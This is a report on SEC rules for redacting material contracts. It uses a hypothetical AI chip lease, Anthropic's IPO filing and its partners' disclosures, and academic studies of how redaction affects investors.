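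An SEC order allowing a company to keep parts of a contract secret lasts for a set time. In 1997 the SEC's staff thought secrecy beyond a contract's minimum term was usually inappropriate, and in 2001 they generally limited extensions to ten years for the longest contracts. The current guidance has no fixed maximum. When an order is about to expire, the company can publish the full contract or apply for more time. It can apply with a short form if the SEC first granted the order less than three years ago, but after that it has to make its whole case again.

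After three years the company can also switch to redaction under Item 601 by filing the contract again with brackets and the first-page statement. The SEC's staff expected many companies, if not most, to do this. These redactions don't expire, so the company can keep the information out of its filings as long as it remains immaterial and private, without having to justify the secrecy again every few years.

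| | Redaction under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) | Application under Rule 406 or Rule 24b-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges first | The company | The SEC's staff |
| What the company must show | The term is immaterial and the company keeps it private | The term is immaterial, a Freedom of Information Act exemption covers it, and secrecy needs to last as long as requested |
| What the staff receive | The public version, and the full text only if they ask | The full text and a written justification every time |
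| What the public sees | A note in the index, a statement on the first page, and brackets | Marks in the exhibit and a published order |
| How long secrecy lasts | No expiry date | Until the date in the order, unless the staff extend it |
| If the staff disagree | They can require the company to restore the text | They can ask for a narrower request or deny it |

Few companies now choose to apply. Some still have to, because certain filings have no self-redaction rule. One is Schedule 13D, which investors file when they acquire more than 5% of a public company's shares. Applying also benefits a cautious company, because the staff see the hidden text before investors buy. A court could still disagree with the staff about whether that text was material.

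In a footnote to the 1997 bulletin, the SEC's staff noted that Rule 406 appears to allow omissions from parts of a filing other than exhibits, and told companies that wanted one to contact the staff before filing publicly. This is unlikely to help an AI company much, because the same bulletin rules out omitting anything that Regulation S-K specifically requires, except in unusual circumstances, and the regulation covers most of what a prospectus contains.

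### A worked example: leasing chips

Suppose that a hypothetical AI company with annual revenue of $36 billion leases 400,000 chips from a cloud supplier for five years. The lease provides 60% of its computing power, so the company must file the contract. It would like to black out five clauses:

- Total commitment: the company must pay about $42 billion over the five years, whether or not it uses the chips.
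- Unit price: the rent is $2.40 per chip per hour.
- Revenue trigger: if the company's annual revenue falls below $30 billion, the supplier can demand the next year's rent, about $8.4 billion, in advance.
- Termination right: after the third year, the supplier can end the lease on 180 days' notice.
- Cluster specification: an attachment gives the number and model of the chips, the network layout, the cooling system and the street address.

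The company has to publish the total commitment because it is larger than a year's revenue and the company would owe it even if demand for its models collapsed. In 1997 the SEC's staff listed "take-or-pay" clauses, which oblige a customer to pay for goods it may never use, among the terms that can be material. Redacting the figure from the exhibit would achieve little, since Item 303 requires the company to discuss its material cash needs in the prospectus.

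The company can normally black out the unit price. Prices are a standard example of a sensitive term, and an investor who knows the total bill can usually manage without the hourly rate. The company must also hide the number of chips, because a rival could use it to work out the price. Over five years, 400,000 chips running around the clock provide 17.5 billion chip-hours (400,000 × 8,760 hours × 5), so a $42 billion bill comes to $2.40 per chip-hour. Investors still need a rough idea of what the company is buying, so the prospectus can give a range. If it describes a cluster of between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, readers can tell only that the price is between $1.92 and $3.20 per chip-hour.

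The price could become material later. If newer chips cut the market rate to $1.20, the company would be paying about $4.2 billion a year more than a competitor renting the same capacity at that rate. It would then have to disclose the approximate size of that disadvantage before selling shares, even if it could still keep the exact rate confidential.

The company has to disclose the revenue trigger, including the $30 billion threshold. A 17% fall in revenue would let the supplier demand $8.4 billion just when the company was short of money, and investors could not judge how likely that was if the company published the clause but hid the threshold. If the threshold were $3 billion, the company might be allowed to black out the trigger, because revenue would have to fall by more than 90% to reach it, and by then the company would probably have failed anyway.

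The company must also publish the termination right, with its starting date and notice period, because it could lose 60% of its computing power within six months. Investors need the clause to interpret the $42 billion total commitment, since about $16.8 billion of it falls in the last two years, when the supplier can end the contract. Advertising a five-year supply of chips while blacking out the supplier's right to end it after three would be a half-truth. The company can black out lesser details of termination, such as the hourly fee for help moving data.

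The company can leave out most of the cluster specification. Technical specifications are another standard example of terms that companies may redact, and because these are in an attachment, the company can omit it and list its subject instead. But if the supplier has not yet received the chips, the company must disclose when they are expected and what happens if they arrive late. The company must also describe its material properties, so investors may learn the state where the data centre is located.

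Item 601 contains no exception for security, even though terrorists or foreign agents might be interested in the street address. The company can redact the address because investors do not need it and the company keeps it private. The danger of publishing a material contract term does not make the term eligible for redaction.

The company should not black out the supplier's name, which appears throughout the lease. In 1997 the staff gave the name of a key supplier as an example of a fact that may be material, and investors cannot judge the risk of losing 60% of the company's computing power without knowing who provides it.

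### Whether companies should judge their own redactions

The SEC justified the 2019 change mainly by its savings, since applications took up lawyers' and employees' time and could delay a transaction. It expected any harm to investors to be minimal. The law firm Reed Smith had told the Commission that the burden fell disproportionately on smaller companies. Supporters also pointed out that the standard for what a company could hide would stay the same, and that SEC staff could still review any redaction.

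The SEC's figures seem to support the change. In fiscal 2018 the SEC received 1,239 requests for confidential treatment and granted 1,188, or about 96%, so checking all of them in advance looks like a waste of effort.

But the approval rate does not measure how much the staff changed before they approved a request. In 1997 the staff reported that they frequently sent applications back and that companies often had to amend the public filing too. A company that restored half its deletions and then received an order would count as a success in the 2018 figures. Companies probably also asked to delete less when they knew that the SEC staff would read the full text.

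The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the change for this reason, warning that companies would redact much more than the staff would have approved. The SEC answered that companies must still mark every omission and that the staff could still question it. Both points are true, but a bracket shows only that something is missing, so the staff must decide whether to ask for the full contract before seeing what the company removed.

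The risk of a lawsuit is a stronger safeguard, since buyers in an IPO need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. But they first have to find out that a hidden term was material, and often they would learn this only when the term caused a loss, for example when the supplier in the chip lease gave notice. By then it may be too late to sue, because section 13 of the Securities Act bars section 11 claims brought more than three years after the offering.

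A company has little to lose by redacting too much and seeing whether the SEC's staff object. If they make it restore a passage, it files an amended exhibit without having to explain why, so it risks little embarrassment. In 2019 the SEC considered requiring an explanation but thought it might draw too much attention to the restored text. A careful reader can still find that text by comparing the two versions.

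Letting a company decide for itself what to redact is a poor fit for a frontier AI company that depends on a few enormous computing deals, because a single hidden clause could affect the value of the whole business, though the rule is sensible for a company with hundreds of routine contracts, none of which could ruin it. The staff could address this without a new rule by asking every such AI company for the full text of the contracts on which it substantially depends. An IPO would involve few of these, and the staff already spend months reviewing the registration statement. Researchers have studied whether companies have hidden more since 2019.

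### SEC proposals in 2026

*A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) describes six sets of rule changes that the SEC had proposed this year as of 1 September. None of the changes it describes concerns redaction, but two of this year's proposals could affect which contracts companies file and when.

On 5 May the SEC proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. The new half-year report, Form 10-S, would include the exhibits that Item 601 requires, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. A company files a new material contract with the report that covers the signing date. A large company that signed a computing deal in January would therefore have until about 9 August to publish the contract, instead of about 10 May. It would still have to announce a material deal made outside the ordinary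 course of business soon after signing, but the announcement need not include the contract.

The other proposal, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), dates from 13 November and lists Item 601 among the rules it would amend. Companies must currently file every pay contract with a director or a "named executive officer", a group that usually includes the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executives. The proposal would limit named executive officers to people who served as chief executive or chief financial officer during the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Companies may leave out other executives' pay contracts if they are immaterial. Unless the SEC also changes that exception, an AI company could argue that its chief scientist's contract is immaterial,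 even though losing the chief scientist might worry investors more than losing the chief financial officer.

The SEC may make wider changes to Regulation S-K. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, complained in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the regulation produces a great deal of plainly immaterial information, and announced that he had ordered a comprehensive review. By September the SEC had not proposed the resulting changes. Haughey expected them to take until the middle of 2027 (his alert has "mid-2017", an obvious misprint). If OpenAI goes public in the first half of that year, as it now plans, it will probably redact its contracts under the 2020 wording.

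## What Anthropic and its business partners withheld and revealed

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement and blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements among them. It described its largest cloud computing contracts in the prospectus but did not file them. Investors could fill some of the gaps from documents that Anthropic's suppliers and backers had published, because many of those companies have their own shareholders to inform.

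### What the exhibits show

Most of the exhibits are routine. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists them, including charter documents, employee share plans, two office leases and the auditors' consents. The exhibits that matter most for computing power are a chip lease and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

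The Broadcom financing is the largest. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of these fees in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter rather than paying it, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

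Anthropic could hardly have called these rates immaterial, because they show investors what it costs to defer its rent and how much more it would cost if the relationship with Broadcom went wrong.

Google and Amazon also sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it and finance it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms given in the prospectus. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030, depending partly on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google may own at most 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon at most 12%, unless they waive these limits.

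### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic marked each gap with three asterisks in square brackets and cited the SEC rule that allows a company to redact terms that are both immaterial and private. According to Rijo, the hidden terms include the price of each pod of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the capacity units behind Amazon's, and several conversion prices. (A pod is a group of chips wired together to work as one machine.)

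The pod price is the easiest redaction to defend. Rivals buy similar chips and could use the figure in their own negotiations. Investors already know that the Broadcom notes can cover up to $42 billion of fees, and they would need to know more only if Anthropic were badly overpaying. Anthropic described one expensive arrangement in general terms in its amendment of 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two costs, one of which was $5.0 billion of short-term computing. Anthropic said this computing cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts.

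Google's revenue targets matter because Google can defer its money if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded the targets, but the agreement runs to 2030 and later targets may be much higher. The sum is fairly small for Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A reasonable investor could probably do without the exact targets for now. That would change if Anthropic expected to miss one, because its statement about past success would then be a half-truth, or if its cash ran low, because weak revenue could then delay the funding when Anthropic needed it.

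Amazon's capacity units would help a rival estimate how fast Anthropic's computing power will grow. Outsiders already know the rough scale. Anthropic's April deal with Amazon covered up to five gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a June attempt to reconstruct the company's finances from public sources. Investors don't need the units if they know roughly when Anthropic expects to reach each milestone and whether Amazon could delay the money by building its data centres late.

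The conversion prices are the hardest to judge. A conversion price determines how many shares a lender receives for each dollar it has lent, so a low price leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Amazon, for example, still holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans that it could not convert without exceeding its 12% limit, according to Zinner. These loans have become very valuable because they convert into shares at prices set when Anthropic was a much smaller company.

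Investors can work out the average conversion price on those loans even if Anthropic has hidden it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September, or about $70.91 a share. Dividing the total by the value per share gives about 1.84 billion shares, and dividing the $6.2 billion of loans by that number gives a conversion price of about $3.40, compared with the $83 that buyers paid in the IPO. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that trading opened at a valuation of just over $2 trillion. At that valuation, the shares behind the notes amount to roughly a tenth of the company.

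The same calculation does not work for money that Google and Amazon have yet to provide. Suppose Anthropic drew all $35 billion and issued the shares at half their market price. The two companies would receive shares worth $70 billion, and the other shareholders would lose about $35 billion, a little over 2% of the company's value at the IPO price. If the price Google and Amazon pay were fixed at the level of an earlier funding round, the loss could be several times larger. Investors therefore need to know whether that price is fixed or follows the market, but they don't need the exact number if it follows the market closely.

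Anthropic numbered the financing agreements in the 4 series, which Regulation S-K uses for documents that define the rights of security holders. The rule it cited for its redactions covers contracts that a company must file under paragraph 10, which raises the question of whether the rule applies to these agreements. Financing on this scale probably falls under both paragraphs 4 and 10, in which case the numbering makes no difference.

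### The computing contracts that Anthropic did not file

The exhibits include no contract for cloud services with Google, Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that rents computing power to Anthropic. Investors had to rely on summaries of them in the prospectus:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
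| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not fix it, or for blocks of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

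Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to buy computing power based on Google's own chips for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. It left that estimate out of its table of obligations because the cost depends on how much capacity it receives and on what terms.

Anthropic disclosed its total compute commitments in stages. Its October filing said "more than $" and left the number blank (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). A week later, Anthropic filled in $895.4 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part subject to conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion. On 10 November, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030,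 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Investors had the final figure for eight days before the registration statement became effective.

Item 601 does not require a company to explain why it has not filed a contract, so outsiders can only infer Anthropic's reason. It probably relied on the exception for contracts made in the ordinary course of business. That exception generally would not cover a contract with a supplier that Anthropic substantially depends on or that the registration statement names as a shareholder.

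Anthropic has a good argument that it does not depend on any one of the three big cloud companies. Google's minimum is about 13% of the $900.9 billion, Amazon's 12% and Microsoft's 5%.

The argument is weaker for SpaceXAI. Anthropic expected to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered in December 2026. Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month. If its spending on other suppliers stayed at or below that level, SpaceXAI would account for at least nearly half of Anthropic's computing costs, though the share may be lower because other contracts are growing too. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and SpaceX can withdraw this capacity on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic told investors about the notice period, so it did not hide the main danger, but it should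 probably have filed the contract as well.

Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry no votes. Anthropic describes the holders of this class on the cover of its prospectus as primarily "strategic business partners". Cape Fear Advisors point out that a company identifies its principal holders and related parties by their voting shares. The sections of the prospectus on such insiders therefore don't cover Google and Amazon, even though they are among Anthropic's most important investors, lenders and suppliers.

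Item 601, however, refers to security holders "named in the registration statement". Google and Amazon literally fit that description because the prospectus names both and describes their stakes. Anthropic could reply that the phrase means only the holders it must list in the ownership table. That reading makes the rule easier to apply, but it allows a company to keep a contract with a major investor out of the exhibits by giving that investor non-voting shares. The rule exists because an investor that is also a supplier may get better terms than an unrelated supplier would, and non-voting shares don't remove that risk.

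There is a similar gap in the leases. As of 30 June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The leases among its exhibits cover two offices and one set of chips, so investors cannot read the terms for most of the data centres Anthropic will depend on.

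The summaries in the prospectus give investors most of what they need, including the minimum payments, the dates and the main exit terms. But a summary can omit an important clause without showing that anything is missing. Zinner notes that "certain adjustments and exceptions" apply to the payments Anthropic must make if it spends less than the Google and Amazon minimums. A 5% adjustment would change what it owes by more than $11 billion. If Anthropic had filed the contracts with redactions, readers could at least have seen where it had removed text. Investors therefore lose more information from the contracts it did not file than from the prices it blacked out.

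### How a secret escapes through a partner's filing

Each party to a contract must make its own disclosures. SpaceX went public first, so its prospectus revealed Anthropic's computing deal about five months before Anthropic's own did. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, after a reduced fee for May and June that SpaceX did not specify, and that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* states that the agreement covered capacity in two clusters of data centres until May 2029, and that either side could end it on 90 days' notice.

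SpaceX had good reason to publish these terms because it was asking investors to value a new computing business, and a customer paying $15 billion a year made that business look much more solid. Anthropic was not selling shares to the public at the time and had little to gain from telling its rivals what it paid.

Once SpaceX had published the fee, Anthropic could not have redacted it from an exhibit of its own, because the figure was no longer private. But a partner's disclosure can soon become outdated. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about two and a half times the figure in SpaceX's prospectus each month at full capacity.

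Broadcom was more specific than Anthropic about their plans. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of computing capacity from 2027. In a filing the same day, Broadcom put the amount at about 3.5 gigawatts. It also warned that Anthropic's use of this capacity depended on its "continued commercial success", as the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic's announcement focused on meeting customer demand, while Broadcom had to consider its shareholders, who would suffer if Anthropic could not pay. In September, Broadcom indicated on a conference call that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026).

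On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed publicly, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described another part of the arrangement. A new company will borrow money to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will support the chips' resale value up to the amount of the senior loans, so the senior lenders do not have to rely only on Anthropic and the market price of used chips.

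Partners can also reveal where Anthropic's computers will be. In July the data-centre company TeraWulf filed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, which Cape Fear Advisors identify as one of Anthropic's deals. An AI company that wants to keep such a site secret for security reasons has to agree with the landlord in advance on what the landlord will publish, because redacting its own copy of the lease does not redact the landlord's. Even then, the agreement cannot override the landlord's duty to its own investors.

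In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus of 10 November with what its partners had filed during the year. They counted 18 relationships, such as a supply contract or a shareholding:

| Who named the other party | Relationships |
| --- | --- |
| Both companies | 4 |
| Only Anthropic | 8 |
| Only the partner | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

Some partners named Anthropic even though Anthropic did not name them. One is Akamai, a cloud company, which Anthropic has committed to pay about $11.6 billion over seven years. That is little more than 1% of Anthropic's total commitments, but the yearly payments equal 39% of Akamai's revenue. Akamai told its investors that the agreement was "no longer immaterial". Both companies' disclosure decisions could be right, because whether an agreement is material depends on the size of the disclosing company.

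Most of the suppliers in the comparison fit the same pattern. The four whose Anthropic contracts equal 39% or more of their revenue each named Anthropic in at least one filing in 2026. Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) did not, and their contracts equal only 2.1% and 4.1% of their revenue, respectively. Amazon is the exception, because it named Anthropic even though its contract equals just 1.5% of its revenue. Seven companies are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that an AI company can keep a contract quiet more easily when the supplier is very large.

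In some filings, partners disclosed their deals with Anthropic without naming it. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus, then called it "Customer B" in a later quarterly report. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to identify the customer. Alphabet reported a commitment of $20.0 billion to "a private company". Readers could identify that company once Anthropic described $20 billion of further financing from Google in its own prospectus.

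On 1 October, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's IPO filing described potential conflicts of interest arising from the Broadcom loan. Anthropic published the filing 25 days later. Someone who knew what was in the draft had evidently talked to Reuters. Confidential submission keeps a draft off EDGAR, but dozens of bankers, lawyers and accountants still handle it.

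### OpenAI's contracts in its suppliers' filings

Outsiders depend even more on suppliers for information about OpenAI, which has not published a registration statement. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, disclosed an OpenAI contract worth up to $11.9 billion during its IPO in March 2025. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in stages that depend on how many chips OpenAI deploys and on AMD's share price. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD's shareholders needed to know these terms because OpenAI's shares would dilute theirs, but they did not need to know what OpenAI pays for each chip.

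Suppliers' disclosures are a poor substitute for a prospectus, because a supplier tells its investors how much business it has won but may not explain how the customer can cancel. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. It classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The cancellation terms are known, at least in outline, for about 98% of Anthropic's contracts by value, while most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

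The difference matters because the totals are so large. If its revenue disappointed, OpenAI would be far better off if it could cancel half of its $730 billion in commitments than if it had to pay all of it. Private buyers of OpenAI's shares can ask the company for the terms, but shareholders of its listed suppliers usually cannot, even though they bear part of the risk.

### What the SEC's letters could show

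SpaceX completed its IPO in June, so SEC staff could release their comment letters to the company from about mid-July. They can release their letters to Anthropic from mid-December. Both sets would be most useful for showing whether the staff asked why a large computing contract was missing from the exhibits, since investors cannot detect such an omission themselves.

Anthropic's first amendment offers little evidence of whether the staff made the company restore redacted text. Anthropic refiled four exhibits with it, including its certificate of incorporation, and any restored text would appear in a refiled contract. But Rijo compared the two versions and concluded that Anthropic had amended the document to update its accounts rather than to answer the staff's comments. The staff may also have raised their concerns before October, in which case readers would have to compare the earlier drafts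 to see what Anthropic restored.

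## What studies show about redaction and investors

Outsiders cannot read what a company has blacked out, so researchers study which companies redact, how their shares trade afterwards and how their businesses perform later. Most of the evidence comes from before 2019, the year the SEC stopped requiring companies to ask its staff before redacting.

### Valuable secrets or bad news

There are two competing explanations for why companies redact. The secrets hypothesis is that they are protecting information rivals could exploit, such as a price they could undercut. The bad-news hypothesis is that managers are hiding something that would lower the share price, such as a contract on poor terms.

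Under both hypotheses, investors should be wary at first. Buyers who cannot tell a valuable secret from an embarrassing one will pay less for the shares, and trading them will cost more. The predictions differ only for later years. A company that protected a real advantage should do better than its competitors, while one that hid bad news should do worse, perhaps with a sudden fall in its share price when the news comes out. Prices and trading costs can therefore show that redaction worries investors, but data on later performance are needed to tell whether the worry was justified.

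### Trading costs and first-day prices

A share dealer might buy a share at $9.90 and sell it at $10.10. Part of that 20-cent gap covers the risk of trading with someone who knows more about the company. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that this part of the gap was larger when companies redacted contracts. They also found that fewer of these companies' shares changed hands, and that investors could trade fewer shares without moving the price.

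Verrecchia and Weber also found more redaction in competitive industries, which fits the secrets hypothesis. They found more at loss-making companies too, which fits the bad-news hypothesis at least as well as the secrets hypothesis. Companies redacted less when they were issuing long-term debt, presumably because lenders wanted to see the terms. The sample covered only small companies in a single year, 2001, according to Fei's *Nondisclosure and analyst behavior* (2019).

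*Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) is the study closest to Anthropic's situation. It examined 2,199 US companies that went public from 1996 to 2011 and found that about 40% had redacted at least one material agreement. Those that redacted tended to be younger, spend more on research, have venture capital backing and face more competition.

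The researchers measured underpricing, which is how far the first day's closing price exceeds the price that IPO buyers paid. A company whose shares jump on the first day could have sold them for more. Average underpricing was about 21%, and redaction added about seven percentage points after the researchers controlled for other known causes, according to Boone's summary of the paper (2016). Companies that redacted information also took an average of 13 days longer to go public. During the first three years, their share prices moved more for company-specific reasons than those of other companies. The difference disappeared by the fourth year, once investors had seen some results.

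Professional analysts did not make up for the missing information either. Fei used the SEC's orders on confidential treatment from May 2008 onwards to compare redacting companies with similar ones that did not redact. More analysts followed the redacting companies, but the analysts' profit forecasts were less accurate and differed more from one another.

### How redacting companies perform later

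Boone and colleagues' results on later performance support the secrets hypothesis. In the three years after their IPOs, redacting companies were more profitable than others in their industries, and their sales grew faster. Their insiders also sold shares more slowly than insiders at other companies, whereas managers who knew of hidden bad news would have had reason to sell quickly.

Tian and Yu (2018), in *Redact When Competitors Act*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They collected redactions from new contracts by hand and found that companies were more likely to redact when new rivals started selling similar products, but only if those rivals had more cash or less debt than they did. Companies that redacted under this threat gained market share and earned higher returns for shareholders. The gains were concentrated among companies that had redacted research and licensing contracts,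 which are the most likely to contain technical secrets.

The best evidence for the bad-news hypothesis is Bao, Kim and Su's *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?* (2022). Outsiders can't observe what a company's managers know, so the researchers used short selling as a stand-in. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and earlier research had found that they know much of what managers know. The researchers removed the part of short selling that had other explanations and treated the rest as a measure of hidden bad news. The measure passed several checks. When it was high, share prices later did worse than expected, insiders bought fewer shares, and companies were more likely to have overstated results that they later had to correct.

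Companies with more hidden bad news on this measure asked the SEC for more redactions in the following quarter, even after Bao and colleagues allowed for competition. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022), the link was stronger when more of the chief executive's pay was tied to the share price, when the company faced less risk of lawsuits, or when large investors watched it less closely. Companies that made more requests were also more likely to see their share price crash in the following year.

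The same study also found support for the secrets hypothesis. Companies that redacted when the measure was high later did worse, but those that redacted when it was low later did better. So some companies hide bad news and others protect secrets, and averaging them together can make both patterns hard to see. The companies in Boone and colleagues' sample did well on average, but some of them may still have redacted to hide bad news.

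A single case can also fit both hypotheses. Bao and colleagues mention that Tesla made almost 3,000 redactions over two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. The losses may have given Tesla a reason to hide information from investors, but it was also starting production of the Model 3, so it had supply terms that rivals would have liked to see.

Some motives for redaction fit neither hypothesis. Bao, Su and colleagues found in *Takeover Threats and Mandatory Disclosure Avoidance* that managers facing a possible takeover redact more than others. Su reports in *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs* that companies under tougher scrutiny from the tax authorities also redact more. Those authorities read public filings when deciding whom to examine. A company that hides a contract term from tax inspectors may have no trade secret to protect and no bad news to keep from shareholders, though the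 term could become bad news if the inspectors find it.

### Whether companies tell investors more elsewhere

Redaction would harm investors less if companies made up for it with other information. Heinle, Samuels and Taylor (2022), in *Disclosure Substitution*, predicted that they would, because other disclosures can reveal less to rivals. A contract shows individual prices and quantities, while a forecast of total profit gives investors roughly what they need without revealing how the company will earn it.

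The data covered 27,401 company-years (one company in one year). Managers issued a forecast in 50% of the years in which the company redacted nothing, 59% of those with one redacted filing, and 72% of those with four or more. But companies that redact may be more likely to publish forecasts anyway. When the researchers compared each company with itself in other years, redaction raised the chance of a forecast by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 in the raw data.

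The extra information may not help investors much either. Barth, Landsman and colleagues found that companies issue more earnings forecasts and more news of other kinds when they redact, but only the other news reduced the uncertainty that came with redaction. An earnings forecast is probably too general to replace a missing contract term, such as whether a supplier can cancel a lease.

### Before and after 2019

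*Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) examines the effects of the 2019 change. *Redacted* (2023), SMU Cox business school's account of the research, reports that redactions became 23% more frequent. Profitable companies and those with high research spending were among the most likely to start redacting, which suggests that many of the companies new to redacting had real secrets to protect.

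The researchers could not read the hidden text, so they judged its importance from how the market behaved. They measured how quickly share prices absorbed information in the 253 trading days, about a year, after filings made from January 2007 to April 2019. For example, if two shares both end that year 20% higher, but one had risen 15% after three months and the other only 5%, investors understood the first company sooner. Prices adjusted more slowly after companies filed redacted contracts than after they filed complete ones. Insiders also bought and sold more shares just after a redacted filing, which would make sense if they knew something useful that the filing left out.

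After the 2019 change, insider trading rose more around redacted filings than it had before, but share prices took no longer to adjust. Thompson and colleagues conclude that at least some redacted text matters to investors and that less SEC oversight may not be good for them. The evidence on insiders supports this, but the evidence on prices counts against it, because prices should have taken longer to adjust if companies had started hiding much more important information.

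Bao, Gong and Su interpret insiders' purchases after redacted filings as a way to show confidence in the company. Sales are more worrying, because insiders who sold after a redacted filing made larger profits over the next six months, particularly when the company had private bad news or trade secrets.

Studies of the old system suggest that the SEC's staff did some screening, though not consistently. Critics of the change had expected the staff to catch abuses. Fei found only 14 denials in a sample of orders. *SEC Confidential Treatment Orders*, a dissertation on how the staff decided, found that companies needing closer monitoring were less likely to win confidential treatment. But companies with visibly poor financial reporting were more likely to win it, even though the staff examined them more closely.

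These results say little about the rule that applies today, because the SEC loosened it again in 2020 by dropping the competitive harm requirement.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Companies choose whether to redact, and those that do already differ from those that don't. Suppose two drug companies go public with identical accounts. One owns an ordinary factory, while the other has licensed an untested drug and redacts the payments due if it works. Investors will find the second company harder to value, and its shares will probably be more volatile and more underpriced. Much of that would be true even if it published the full licence.

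Researchers have several ways to reduce this problem. Fei matched redacting companies with others whose accounts looked similar, which removes differences that outsiders can measure. To address differences that outsiders cannot measure, Fei also used a statistical correction devised by the economist James Heckman. It estimates how likely each company is to redact and adjusts the results for that likelihood, but it relies on assumptions about what drives the choice. The results hardly changed under either method. Still, the most important difference between the companies may be the content of the secret, which no researcher has seen. Tian and Yu, who used similar checks, warn readers against concluding that redaction itself improved performance.

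The cleanest test would compare companies whose redaction requests the SEC had approved or refused at random. The old system was far from this, because SEC staff refused very few requests and did not pick them at random. The 2019 rule change is a better test in one respect, because no individual company chose it. But it applied to every company at once, leaving no similar group under the old rule, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results.

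In 2012 the JOBS Act allowed smaller companies going public to leave out some information that larger ones still had to disclose, including details of executive pay. Barth, Landsman and Taylor (2017), in *The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms*, found greater underpricing among the companies that qualified. Because qualifying depended mainly on revenue rather than on whether a company had something to hide, the finding makes it more plausible that withholding information lowers the price IPO buyers will pay, though the Act covered much more than contract terms.

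### What secrecy could cost in a $10 billion offering

Boone and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of that cost. If underpricing averages 21% overall, 40% of companies redact, and redaction adds seven percentage points, then underpricing averages about 25% for companies that redact and about 18% for those that don't.

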